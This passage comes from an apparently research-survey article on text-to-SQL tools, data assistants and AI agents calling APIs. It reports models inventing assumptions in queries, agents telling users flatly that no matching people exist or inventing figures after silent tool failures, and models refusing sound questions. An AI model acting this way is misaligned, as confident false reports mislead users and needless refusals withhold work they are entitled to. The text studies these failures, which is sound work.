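| "May contain errors" | 67.2% | 63.5% | 90.3% | 82.6% |
| "Is flawed" | 93.1% | 93.6% | 52.3% | 32.1% |

(The figures for withheld SQL include half marks for partial refusals.)

With the ordinary prompt, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49.2 per cent of the flaws. Newer models tended to do better. For example, the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 26.1 per cent with GPT-5.4 to 41.7 per cent with GPT-6.1 Sol.

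Models also wrote SQL for some questions they had flagged as flawed. One question was "How many serious allergies does Mrs. Saundra Monahan have?", but the database did not record how severe an allergy was. GPT-5.4 pointed this out in the reason field and supplied a query that counted all her allergies. That reply is reasonable if the user sees both fields, but a tool that runs the query and displays only the count would not warn the user that it includes allergies of any severity.

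With the third prompt, models judged only 32.1 per cent of the sound questions valid, so much of their apparent skill at finding flaws came from accepting what the prompt told them. Qwen3.5-397B was the extreme case, detecting 96.8 per cent of the flaws but writing SQL for only 0.4 per cent of the sound questions.

### Which flaws models miss

The average for the middle prompt conceals large differences between kinds of flaw.

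| Flaw | Example | Detected with the "may contain errors" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the question | An episode that both won and lost the same award | 97.2% |
| Contradiction with the database | An actor's email address, when no table has one | 92.3% |
| SQL cannot express the request | A forecast of next Wednesday's tweets | 90.0% |
| Needs outside knowledge | Films nominated for an Oscar, when the database has no nominations | 86.1% |
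| Concept with no definition in the data | "Impactful" reviews | 75.7% |
| Missing condition | Coin prices on "that day", with no date given | 61.1% |
| Missing tables or columns | A character's powers, when the model cannot see how the tables connect | 58.6% |
| Ambiguity | The product with the "highest sales", by orders, units or revenue | 24.2% |
| Unclear intent | "What is the situation" with some users' followers | 19.3% |

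A question is clearly out of scope if it has one of four of these flaws: it contradicts the database, asks for something SQL cannot express, needs outside knowledge, or needs tables or columns that are missing. Models detected these four flaws 82 per cent of the time on average, compared with 22 per cent for ambiguity and unclear intent, which a short conversation could have resolved. The overall rate of 67.2 per cent therefore understates how well models recognise out-of-scope requests.

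Missing tables or columns were the hardest of the four to detect. Models may have missed them because the researchers hid only part of what each question needed, which left related columns to use instead. The example of Rossi's courses works the same way.

*Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a database of cancer biomarkers. With the best prompt, Llama 3.3 recognised nearly all the questions about missing columns, but only half of those about missing values, such as genes active in "Martian cancer tissues". It recognised only 3 in 10 questions where several columns could fit. The model could read all the column names but not the millions of values stored in the columns. The study had only ten questions of each kind, and the prompt included similar unanswerable questions from the same set, which made the task easier.

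Lin and colleagues also examined 8,000 failures to see how models made flawed questions look answerable. In 72.6 per cent of them, the model invented an assumption. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, answered the allergy question by counting descriptions that contained words such as "serious" or "severe". That query could easily return zero for a patient with a dangerous allergy, because nothing suggests that the descriptions mention severity. Llama 4 Maverick answered the request for a forecast by counting tweets from past Wednesdays.

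In another 10.8 per cent of the failures, the model misused the information in its prompt, for instance by treating a few sample rows as the whole database. A model that expects a flaw may reject the question for the wrong reason. The share of failures with an invented assumption fell from 81.0 per cent with the ordinary prompt to 31.1 per cent with the one asserting a flaw, while the share with misused information rose from 1.5 to 58.1 per cent.

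The same mistake can cause a false warning. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to write a query for "When did Roma host the Olympic Games?" because Roma did not appear in the sample rows. But the database had the right tables and columns, and only running the query could show whether they included Roma.

### How many warnings would be right

These rates give a rough forecast for a working tool. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, 50 of them flawed, and the tool warns whenever the model detects a flaw or judges a question invalid. With the middle prompt, an average model would catch 67.2 per cent of the flawed questions, or about 34, and miss 16. It would also judge 17.4 per cent of the 950 sound questions invalid, adding about 165 false warnings. About one in six of the 199 warnings would be right.

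The 5 per cent figure is an assumption. Saxer and colleagues cite an earlier study of a commercial text-to-SQL product, in which 20 per cent of users' questions were problematic. The table shows the results at the 20 per cent rate, with the third prompt, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which kept the largest number of sound questions with the middle prompt.

| Case, per 1,000 questions | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | False warnings | Warnings that are right |
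|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average model, "may contain errors", 5% flawed | 34 | 16 | 165 | 17% |
| Average model, "may contain errors", 20% flawed | 134 | 66 | 139 | 49% |
| Average model, "is flawed", 5% flawed | 47 | 3 | 645 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, "may contain errors", 5% flawed | 35 | 15 | 10 | 79% |

The choice of model matters most. Gemini caught about as many flaws as the average model but gave far fewer false warnings, judging 99 per cent of the sound questions valid. With the same prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 caught more flaws (89.8 per cent) but judged only 43.7 per cent of the sound questions valid.

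The number of false warnings also depends on how the tool uses the model's reply. Models sometimes labeled a valid question invalid but still wrote SQL for it. A tool that warned only when the SQL field was empty would give about 92 false warnings instead of 165 and lose only a few correct ones.

Real questions would shift these figures further, because PremiseSQL has equal numbers of all nine flaws. A tool whose users mostly asked ambiguous questions would catch far fewer than two-thirds. Some of the warnings counted as false may also be correct, because not all the original questions are as sound as the benchmark assumes. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) identified 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings that gave different answers. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues,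 2026) traced more than two-thirds of the apparent model failures in Spider, BIRD and a third collection to faulty labels in the benchmarks.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Whether a tool should accept so many false warnings depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. TrustSQL accounts for this harm in its scoring with a penalty, *c*, the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong one.

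| | The tool answers | The tool abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | +1 if right, −*c* if wrong | 0 |
| **Unanswerable question** | −*c* | +1 |

Take the top row first, where abstaining scores zero. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*). The tool should answer when this is above zero:

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0

*p*(1 + *c*) > *c*

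*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

If there is no penalty for a wrong answer, the tool should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1, meaning a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, it should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 10, it should answer only when it is more than 10/11, or about 91 per cent, sure.

The bottom row raises the threshold slightly, because abstaining earns a point when the question has no answer. If the chance of that is *u*, abstaining is worth *u* on average instead of zero, and the threshold becomes (*c* + *u*)/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 10 and a 5 per cent chance that the question is unanswerable, the threshold is 91.4 per cent.

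A needless refusal also inconveniences the user, who has to find the answer some other way. If this inconvenience is scored as a penalty *a*, and the tool gets no credit for abstaining, the threshold falls to (*c* − *a*)/(1 + *c*). When *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 10 and *a* is 1, the threshold is about 82 per cent. An analyst who can check every figure might set a low *c*, while a hospital would want a high one.

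Half of TrustSQL's test questions are unanswerable, so a program that declines everything scores 50 out of 100, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. Lee and colleagues tried 14 methods on four sets of questions. With a penalty of 10, only two of the 56 results beat 50. One was 51.4, and the other was 50.1, from a method that answered only one question in its set. The models were already old at the time, mainly GPT-3.5 and the older T5, so current ones should do better.

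In one of the simplest methods, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question five times and used the answer only if all five agreed. On hospital questions that had answers, this voting lowered the share answered correctly from 82.3 per cent with GPT-3.5 alone to 49.6 per cent. But the published scores imply that it also cut wrong answers from about 18 to 3 per cent. With a penalty of 10 for each wrong answer, the score rose from −93.3 to 20.7.

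The threshold is only as good as the estimate of *p*, and agreement is an imperfect guide to *p* because a model can make the same unsupported assumption five times. The system by Alrashed and colleagues instead checks the finished SQL and abstains when the check gives low confidence, so the user at least learns that the tool has failed.

A claim that a cautious system makes no silent errors depends on which errors are counted. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) compares a small model whose output must pass a set of rules with a larger model that has no such rules. On 80 tasks, the larger model gave 4 silent wrong answers and answered all 16 ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. The smaller system gave no silent wrong answers by the paper's count, which covers only answerable questions, but it answered 9 unanswerable questions and 12 ambiguous ones when it should have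 declined or asked. It also declined 12 questions it could have answered.

### Asking a question or explaining what is missing

A tool that can ask for clarification doesn't have to abstain when a question is ambiguous. Sullutrone and colleagues call a question ambiguous if it has at least two correct queries that can give different results, and unanswerable if it has none. "List recent courses" is ambiguous because "recent" could mean this term or the past five years, so the tool should ask which is meant. A request for the university's administrative staff is unanswerable because the database has no staff records, so the tool should explain what is missing.

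Whether a question is ambiguous or unanswerable can depend on what information the tool has about the user. Sullutrone and colleagues class "What are my courses?" as ambiguous because the correct query differs for each student, and the tool needs only the identity of the person asking. A request for letter grades is unanswerable if the database stores numbers and nobody has supplied the conversion rule.

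ABISS contains 5,855 questions on 22 databases. Three language models wrote the questions, and ten automatic checks removed nearly two-thirds of the candidates. Two experts then reviewed a sample of 130. They agreed with the assigned category 90.8 per cent of the time but found only 83.1 per cent of the reference SQL correct, so the scores below are approximate.

The researchers tested ten models in conversations with users played by other models. A tested model could write SQL, explain why the question had no answer, or ask up to three clarifying questions. The simulated user was given the intended meaning but revealed it only if a clarifying question addressed the real ambiguity.

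The tested models first had to classify each question, and they wrongly labelled about half of the ambiguous ones as answerable. This decision largely determined what they did next. After this mistake, they asked for clarification in only 15 per cent of conversations, compared with 80 per cent when the researchers supplied the correct label for the same questions.

The next table shows how often the final SQL matched the intended meaning of an ambiguous question, averaged over the ten models.

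| Condition | Databases from BIRD | Databases from Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, but the model must answer at once | 20.3% | 24.8% |
| Model's own label, and it may ask | 53.7% | 68.0% |
| Correct label, and it may ask | 64.6% | 78.9% |
| Correct label, and the model knows the intended meaning from the start | 72.4% | 84.6% |

The first row is low partly because each ambiguous question appears twice in the test, with a different intended meaning each time, so a model that always gives the same single answer can be right at most half the time. The comparison between the last two rows is more informative. Once the simulated user had given a relevant reply, models wrote SQL almost as accurately as when they knew the meaning from the start. They lost most of the remaining points in conversations where they never asked what the user meant.

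The first clarifying question usually decided the outcome. If the model asked about a secondary technical point, such as the order of the results, instead of the real ambiguity, it went on to ask a relevant question in only 7 per cent of cases. When models answered without asking, they tended to default to the same reading. Where at least five models each leaned towards a particular reading of a question, 94 per cent of them leaned towards the same one. A developer who compares several models' answers may therefore see agreement and wrongly conclude that the question was clear.

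Models did better at explaining what was missing. On the BIRD databases, a panel of judging models accepted 82.4 per cent of the explanations for unanswerable questions, and 89.7 per cent when the tested model had the correct label. The panel accepted slightly more explanations than human reviewers did.

These results assume users who are more cooperative than real people. The simulated users never gave vague or mistaken replies or changed their minds. Real users also tire of being asked frequent questions, so Xu and colleagues propose giving both answers when a user's question has two readings.

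In one of their examples, an analyst asks for the average rental price per day of two films. One costs $6 for two days and the other $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2. Dividing the average price, $6, by the average duration, four days, gives $1.50. The four models that Xu and colleagues tested could usually compute either figure when the request specified it. When the request left the choice open, they returned both in only 15 to 58 per cent of the cases where they could compute both.

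A method that first decides whether a request is open and then computes each reading separately did much better. The share of open requests for which it returned every reading was 29 to 63 percentage points higher than with a single answer. In simulated conversations, it also needed 35 to 41 fewer user replies per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. Commercial products mostly stop instead of computing each reading. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions it classes as ambiguous, while Databricks' Genie asks for clarification when its operator has instructed it to. However, returning two answers does not help when a question has no correct reading.

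### Whether people catch a wrong query

None of these experiments involved people acting on the answers. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, studied 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Half used a commercial text-to-SQL tool based on GPT-4o, and half wrote queries by hand. Everyone worked on the same 12 questions from BIRD, with hints naming the columns to use. The tool displayed its SQL next to the question, and users could edit the query before running it.

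Those conditions favour checking, yet the tool's users got 46 per cent of the questions right, against 64 per cent for people writing by hand. They were also 31 per cent faster per question. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one session in which the tool kept timing out.

Queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result accounted for 34 of the 65 wrong answers from the tool's users and 26 of the 43 from people who wrote queries by hand, so these silent errors also happen without a language model. For the question "How many authors are named Adam?", four of the tool's ten users submitted a query that matched any name containing "Adam". It also counted Abigail Adams and Douglas Adams, and returned 39 instead of 21.

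Participants' positive remarks were a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. The researchers analysed the 11 participants whose spoken comments were clear enough. Those in the tool group made positive remarks on 23 questions and got 10 of them wrong. The flat fee of $100 may have encouraged some participants to accept an answer without checking it. Every question had an answer, so the study did not test whether people notice when a database lacks what they asked for.

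Ipeirotis and Zheng state that their data cannot show whether people notice when a query is wrong but gives no sign of it. The system did not record the SQL that the model first produced, so the logs look the same whether a participant repaired a bad query or received a good one. They propose planting wrong queries and counting how many each group catches before accepting the result.

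## A data assistant that answers only questions it can express

In the text-to-SQL tools described so far, a language model writes the query, and the model, a later check or the user has to catch any mistake. Wu proposes keeping language models away from the query altogether. The central rule of his paper *Never the Number*, published in August 2026, is that a component that can make things up may influence which question the system answers, but never which value it returns.

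The paper draws on his work on Apple's data assistant between 2021 and 2024. The assistant ran for about two years and served sales staff who asked about sales, stock, forecasts and visitor numbers at shops across a large region. The staff could not read SQL and never saw any.

The assistant could answer only questions that fit one of a few thousand templates, such as "What are the [product] sales by [store class] in [city]?" For each template, someone who knew the database had recorded which table held the answer, which columns to use and how to combine the figures.

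### Four roles and a confirmation

Wu divides the work among four roles, two of which must follow fixed rules.

| Role | What it does | Can it use a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Picks out details the user has given, such as a product or city, and leaves the rest blank | Yes |
| Elicitor | Chooses what to ask the user next and words the question | Yes |
| Grounder | Finds the supported question that matches the details, or reports that there is none | No |
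| Compiler | Turns the supported question into a query, always the same query for the same question | No |

The program repeats the following loop for each message.

1. The interpreter adds the new details to its record of the conversation.
2. If the details conflict, the elicitor names the conflict and asks the user to resolve it.
3. If the grounder finds a supported question, the system restates it and asks the user to confirm. After a yes, the compiler writes the query, the database runs it and the system puts the result into a sentence.
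4. If details are missing but the conversation is making progress, the elicitor asks for one of them.
5. Otherwise, the system lists the nearest questions it can answer.

In one of Wu's examples, a user types only "sales". The system asks for more detail, and she adds "phones, premium-tier stores, Riverton". These details fit a template, so the system asks whether she means "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?" When she agrees, the compiler looks up the table and columns for that template. With invented names, its query might look like this:

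```
SELECT store_name, SUM(units_sold)
FROM daily_store_sales
WHERE product = 'phones'
  AND store_class = 'premium-tier'
  AND city = 'Riverton'
GROUP BY store_name
```

If Riverton has two such stores and the database returns 3,100 and 1,900, the reply gives those figures. No language model has calculated them or chosen where to look for them.

Wu gives no sample conversation for an unsupported question, but the loop suggests what would happen. Suppose the user asks for the return rate on phones in Riverton, and no template covers returns. The interpreter records the product and the city but leaves the measure blank. The grounder finds no question that needs only those two details, so the elicitor asks what she wants to know about phones in Riverton. She types "returns", which the system can't use, so it lists its nearest questions, perhaps one about phone sales in Riverton and another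 about phones in stock there. The shop manager in the first section received a plausible answer of 3 instead of such a list.

In Apple's system the list could arrive late, because a run of negative replies or a thumbs-down triggered it. Wu also regrets that the system gained this feature only after users had worked out its limits by trial and error. A list of supported questions also does not show that returns are missing, so the user might still try another wording.

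The template list also supplied the suggestions on each user's home page and the completions offered as they typed, so the system could answer every question it suggested.

### Refusing without a confidence estimate

Wu calls this approach structural abstention. The system declines an unsupported question because it cannot express it, so it does not need to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. In statistical abstention, a system produces a candidate answer and then estimates whether to trust it. An example is TrustSQL's voting method, which used an answer only if five attempts agreed.

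A statistical method can attempt any question, while a structural method is limited to a list that grows only as fast as people write templates. However, developers can read and count the items on that list, and they don't have to set a threshold.

The idea is much older than language models. *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz, 2003) called the questions its system PRECISE would answer "semantically tractable". To qualify, a question must contain a word such as "what" or "which", and every word except fillers such as "the" must match a separate part of the database. The matches must also fit together grammatically.

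A user might ask PRECISE "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?" about a table of jobs with columns for description, company and platform. "System" matches the platform column, and "Unix" can only be a platform. "HP" could be a company or a platform, but PRECISE can use each column only once and "Unix" takes the platform column, so "HP" must be the company. Only one reading remains, so PRECISE writes the query for it. If several remained, it would ask the user to choose.

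Popescu and colleagues proved that PRECISE finds every valid reading of a tractable question, and no invalid ones, if its dictionary and grammatical analysis are correct. In their tests, 97 per cent of restaurant questions, 88 per cent of job questions and 77.5 per cent of geography questions were tractable, and PRECISE made no mistakes on these. Two rival systems, one a Microsoft product, gave some wrong answers because they ignored words they could not process.

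PRECISE rejected "What is the population density of the major cities in the US?" because the database held densities only for states. Its standard response to a rejected question was to ask the user to paraphrase it, which doesn't help when the data is missing.

Many refusals had nothing to do with missing data. *Replication and Generalization of PRECISE* reports that its rebuilt version refused 286 questions, including 94 that lacked a question word and 89 that had more than one reading. A clarifying question might have settled the ambiguous ones. Only 17 contained an unknown word. A later addition to the paper says that a newer version, built after a discussion with Popescu, was doing much better.

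The replication also shows how much the proof depends on the dictionary. The automatically built dictionary was so erratic that the authors added entries by hand. For example, it had 26 meanings for "point", as in "lowest point", and one of them had "state" as a synonym. With a wrong entry like that, PRECISE could produce a query that satisfies every condition of the proof and still answers the wrong question.

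### How a wrong answer can still get through

Wu claims that his system's remaining failures are refusals, which users can see, but the exceptions he lists matter more than this claim suggests. The grounder can refuse only the questions it receives, and an unsupported question may have become a supported one before reaching it.

If the user who wanted a return rate had typed "returns divided by sales", an interpreter that picked out "sales" and ignored the rest would have a product, a measure and a city, which fit a supported question. The system would restate this as a question about phone sales, and only the user could notice that returns were missing. Wu forbids the interpreter to invent details but sets no rule for words it cannot use. PRECISE would have rejected the question because it has to account for every word. Wu's design could adopt that rule, or at least show the unused words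 beside the confirmation.

Apple's system chose a template partly by the kinds of detail in a question, such as a product and a date, and partly by how similar the question was to each template. Questions about the store with the highest sales and the store with the lowest contain the same kinds of detail, so the system would have had to tell them apart by wording. It could also fill gaps from a user's history, such as by assuming the city she usually asked about. Both steps are guesses, so the confirmation has to let the user see when one is wrong.

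The confirmation in Wu's example may not be detailed enough for that. It doesn't give a period for the phone sales in Riverton, so the query above would add up every day in the table. In another example, a user types "phone sales in Riverton" and the system replies with 5,100 for 27 January 2024, a date she never mentioned. The reply at least shows the date, but the example doesn't include the confirmation that the published loop requires before every result. Wu warns that a financial confirmation that omits the accounting basis is worse than none because it gives false assurance, and the same is true of one that omits the period.

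Wu accepts that users may confirm carelessly. Phrasing the confirmation as a question may help, as the trial of Excel's Plan Mode suggested, but someone who has approved dozens of correct confirmations has little reason to read the next one closely. Wu proposes an experiment that would give the same questions to his kind of system and to one where a model writes the query, and count how often users notice errors. He knows of no such study, so he describes his central claim as "an argument from design rather than a measured result".

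A badly written template can also cause silent failures. It would give the same wrong answer to everyone who asked that question, but correcting it once would fix the answer for all of them.

In the design's best example, a user asks for sales at "premium-tier and standard authorized stores" in Riverton. The request looks clear, but a store can belong to both classes. Suppose premium-tier stores sold 500 phones and standard stores sold 700, and both totals include the same 200 phones sold at stores in both classes. Adding the totals gives 1,200, but the stores sold only 1,000. A language model might write a query that counts those 200 phones twice, and nothing in the result would show the error. Wu's system recognises the conflict and suggests asking about one class at a time.

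Yet the reply Wu prints does not mention the overlap, so the user could ask for each total, add them up herself and get the same 1,200. Wu thinks the request has no correct answer. But counting each store once is a reasonable reading, so the request seems ambiguous in Sullutrone and colleagues' sense, and the system could have offered that reading.

### When narrow coverage is worth the price

Wu sets three conditions for accepting such limited coverage:

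- Users take the answer as fact, because they can't or won't inspect the query.
- Their questions repeat a small number of patterns with different details.
- A wrong answer costs more than a refusal.

Sales staff who needed the same few figures every week met all three conditions. An analyst investigating an anomaly meets none of them, because she reads SQL, asks new questions each time and would be slowed down by a list of alternatives. Wu recommends that she use a language model that writes queries. If only the second condition is not met, he suggests answering from templates where possible and passing the rest to a language model.

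Demand at Apple was concentrated enough that the first few hundred templates covered most of it. But Wu's team never recorded how often the system answered directly, asked for details or fell back on its list, so nobody knows how often it turned users away. A small team was able to build the system and run it for two years, but the paper gives no figures for accuracy, speed or adoption, and all the sales figures in its examples are invented.

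The team also built two alternatives in which a language model wrote the SQL. They trained the first on tens of thousands of questions and queries that the template system had produced. It became usable on common questions but gave no sign of which answers were wrong, and the team never deployed it. The second was an AI agent that used other programs to look up store names and dates, then wrote and ran a query. It covered the widest range of questions and left a record of its steps, but it was slower and could take different steps when given the same question again.

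By the end of Wu's time on the project, the agent was replacing the template system. He argues that this supports his case, because the agent left arithmetic to the database and kept a partial record of its work, while the trained model did neither. This is hard to accept, since the agent and the trained model both wrote SQL for a database to run, which makes the difference in arithmetic smaller than he suggests. The agent also breaks his rule, because a model that writes the query influences the value returned. In his own comparison, Wu lists "fluent wrong answer" as the way both the agent and the trained model fail.

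The change may instead mean that wider coverage eventually mattered more than the guarantee, although the paper does not report how the organisation weighed the two. Wu would now keep the fixed core and add an agent for questions that fit no template. He leaves open how an interface should show users that some answers are more reliable than others.

### What commercial data assistants do

Commercial assistants also work within limits that each customer sets, but they generally use language models to write the queries. Snowflake's product guide, *Cortex Analyst*, describes "semantic views", in which a company defines its tables, measures and the links between them. A language model then writes SQL using those definitions, which guide the model but don't fix the query as Wu's templates do.

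Snowflake (2024) described how Cortex Analyst classifies each question before writing any SQL, rejects those that are ambiguous or that SQL cannot answer, and shows similar questions that it can answer. This pre-check fits neither of Wu's categories, because it comes before any candidate answer but still depends on a judgement that can be wrong. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API*, a reply can contain SQL or suggested questions, but never both. When it contains SQL, it can also include a sentence beginning "We interpreted your question as".

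Snowflake's *Onboarding questions in Cortex Analyst* warns that suggested starter questions may have no answer when a language model writes them. Suggestions taken from queries that a person has verified are more dependable.

Customers can also write their own refusals in ordinary language. Snowflake's *Custom instructions in Cortex Analyst* gives an example that rejects all questions about users and tells people to contact their administrator. This lets a company give a reason the user can act on, at least for topics it has anticipated.

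Databricks promises less for its assistant, Genie. *Use a Genie Agent to explore business data* says that when Genie cannot answer, it "might" ask for clarification or explain that it lacks the information. The guide also lists questions that Genie cannot handle well, such as "Why were sales low this quarter?", but recommends a slower mode for investigating causes, so users have to know the limits of each mode.

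Genie has a feature much like Wu's templates. A company can supply verified queries and functions for expected questions, and Genie marks answers that use them as trusted. But Databricks warns that Genie occasionally matches a question to the wrong query or function, and it tells users to check the details. The "trusted" label may make users less likely to check.

Permissions create another silent failure. Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts* states that any question about data the user cannot access "returns an empty response". A manager who asks about refunds and sees an empty table could conclude that there were none and not realize that she needs to ask for access.

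Off-topic questions may also get through. On Databricks' community forum, a customer posting as JohnnyA complained that Genie would answer "What is the weather in Chicago?" even though his team had instructed it to stick to their business. One complaint does not show how common this is.

Copilot for Power BI, Microsoft's software for business reports, may by design answer questions unrelated to a company's data. According to Microsoft's FAQ, it may draw these answers from the language model's general knowledge. This is harmless when someone asks for a definition, but if they ask for average delivery times and the company has not recorded any, they could mistake a general figure for the company's own unless the reply makes its source clear.

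Microsoft's *Create a Fabric data agent*, a guide to a related product that answers questions from company databases, classifies "What is the root cause of our sales spike?" as out of scope. The guide is for people who build the assistant and does not describe what a colleague who asks that question will see.

Power BI also has a warning, but it applies to a whole dataset. According to Microsoft's *Get your data ready for AI usage in Power BI*, users see "friction warnings" about possibly poorer answers when nobody has approved the data for Copilot. Microsoft's *Prepare your data for AI to improve Copilot results (preview)* confirms that the warnings disappear once someone ticks the approval box. A user of approved data would see no such warning even when she asks for something the data does not contain.

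## When the user is an AI agent: tools that report success and return the wrong data

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling other software, so an out-of-scope request can pass between two programs before a person reads anything. A manager who queries Genie herself and gets an empty table can see that it is empty, and she may wonder whether she lacks permission. If an agent had sent the query for her, she would see only its summary, perhaps "There were no refunds."

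### How an empty list becomes a false statement

An agent reaches most tools through an API, a fixed format for requests between programs. The developer gives the model a schema, which describes each tool and its parameters (the fields a request can fill in). The model writes a request, and a program called the harness sends it to the service. The service returns data and a status code. Codes such as 400 indicate a problem. Code 200 means only that the service processed the request without an error, so the data may still not answer the question.

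*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) gives an example from a commercial job-search service. The service's job-type parameter accepts values such as "full_time", "contract" and "fellowship". For the unsupported values "internship", "internships" and "freelance", the service returns zero jobs and code 200, which signals success. If a student asks an agent for internships in Chicago, the agent may conclude that there are none.

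1. The model finds the job-type parameter in the schema and fills in "internship", along with the city.
2. The harness sends the request, which has the right form.
3. The service does not recognise "internship", so it returns an empty list with code 200.
4. The model reads the empty list and tells the student that there are no internships in Chicago.

The response in step 3 comes from the researchers' tests. The student and the agent's reply are hypothetical, because the researchers did not try agents on this service.

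The agent cannot tell whether Chicago has no internships or the service has no such job type. The student knows even less, because she never sees which word the agent sent. If the service files internships under another label, perhaps "temporary", a different request would find them. If it has no label for them, it does not support her request. The researchers found the accepted values by trying likely words, so their list may be incomplete and cannot show whether such a label exists.

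A service can also ignore a filter and return too much. The next table shows four searches of a people directory, all of which returned the success code 200. The directory writes a range of 51 to 200 employees as "51,200".

| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | no limit | 160,884 |

The hyphen in the third search made the directory discard the size limit, so it returned the same count as the search with no limit. An agent could easily report 160,884 vice presidents at companies of 51 to 200 people, an error that is harder to suspect than a count of zero.

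### Limits in prose and limits a machine can check

Li and colleagues used the same comparison to test many services. For each parameter, they sent a basic search, the same search with a valid value, and the same search with an altered value, such as a synonym or a different format. They recorded a silent failure if the altered value returned nothing while the valid one returned results, or if adding the altered value did not change the results of the basic search.

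They scored 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. In 47 cases, the service interpreted the altered value correctly. The other results depended on how the vendor had published the parameter's limits. Some limits were in a form that a program can check, such as a list of permitted values in the schema, and all 111 requests that broke one produced an error. Other limits appeared only in a sentence written for human readers, and 44 of the 61 requests that broke one failed silently.

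The perfect score for checkable limits is weak evidence about the vendors themselves. The researchers reached every service through Monid, an intermediary company they are affiliated with, and Monid's software blocked 110 of the 111 requests before they reached a vendor. An agent that calls a vendor directly may not have that protection. The 44 silent failures are also not independent, since three vendors account for more than half of those in the paper's breakdown. The services were not a random sample, because the researchers used only those that cost at most two cents a call and did not change any data.

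Still, the explanation is convincing, because software can enforce only the limits it can read. Monid's error messages also named the faulty parameter and listed its permitted values, so an agent could correct its request. The vendors' own messages read only "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

Of 2,501 public API descriptions, 40.1 per cent stated at least one limit in prose that was missing from the schema. Only 15.2 per cent of parameters had a checkable limit, but that figure does not measure hidden limits, because many of the other parameters, such as a person's name, need no list of permitted values.

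### What agents told people

The researchers then gave 12 language models ordinary tasks, such as finding engineers or human-resources staff at American companies. The search tool had a department parameter that accepted 18 values, but its description gave only one of them: "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." In all 88 attempts, the models chose a value that the service did not accept. For two parameters whose descriptions listed every accepted value, they made this mistake in only 9 of 178 attempts.

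When the researchers added the department list to the schema, failures fell from 88 out of 88 to 0 out of 89. However, this score measures only whether the service accepted the value. The published list of accepted departments includes "it", "product" and "research" but nothing for engineering. A model asked for engineers would have to pick a related department, and the service would return real people who might not be engineers. When a request is out of scope, a list without an "unsupported" option may lead to a wrong result instead of an empty one.

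A similar error occurred with a car-sales service whose description offered "used or new". When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 attempts and got listings for ordinary used cars. The service accepted "cpo", the abbreviation for certified pre-owned, and adding it to the schema fixed the problem. Li and colleagues call this error a "semantic downgrade". Their comparison of searches cannot detect it because the request is valid and the filter works.

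The researchers let the agents finish their answers to see what users would be told. Of 192 conversations, 94 ended with a search that returned nothing because it used a value the tool did not accept. In 41 per cent of those 94, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28 per cent it did so without any caution. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12 per cent, the agent invented a figure, much as chat assistants in the WildChat logs claimed to have read a page. Most of the answers included some caution, for example that the filter might be wrong, but the user could not check.

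Agents tried another value in only 11 of the 94 conversations, and none recovered. One searched for "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the accepted value was "it". Another agent removed the filter and received results for 42,619,384 people from every department.

The agents' mistakes were unusually easy to spot in these questions because anyone would doubt that America has no engineers. The student doesn't know enough about internships in Chicago to doubt a wrong result. However, the rates come mainly from one badly described parameter. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two other vendors, no search came back empty. One of those services required language codes such as "en" but didn't document this, and the models used them anyway because the codes are a public standard.

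When a search returns nothing, Li and colleagues advise developers to repeat it without the filter, which shows whether the rest of the search works. But if the service then returns 4,000 jobs in Chicago, the student still does not know whether any are internships. Sending a meaningless job type such as "qqq" would be more informative. If the service rejects "qqq" but accepts "internship", the zero is probably correct. If it returns zero for both, the zero is not evidence that there are no internships.

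Incomplete data misleads agents too. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately made tools fail in 2,100 runs with four agents. When a tool refused access to a file, the agents gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 15.3 per cent of runs and mostly admitted that they had no result. When a tool returned only part of the data, the rate was 38.3 per cent. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agent had invented nothing, although the paper calls such answers fabrications. It had added up the rows it received and assumed that there were no others.

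Changing the agent's instructions helps with some of these failures. When Sethi and colleagues added a sentence requiring the model to mark the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, the share of dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. Their questions asked for a particular value, such as an account balance, so a blank or corrupted reply was clearly a failure. But an empty list of jobs looks like the result of a successful search, so a model could reasonably mark it "OK".

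### Where information disappears between the database and the agent

*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examines the whole route from a question to an answer in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. A biological database usually has a website for people and an API for programs. A small program called a wrapper turns the API into a tool that the agent can call.

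The audit counts an interaction as a silent failure if it meets three conditions:

- The call to the tool appears successful.
- The information returned is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task.
- Nothing adequately discloses this to the agent or the user.

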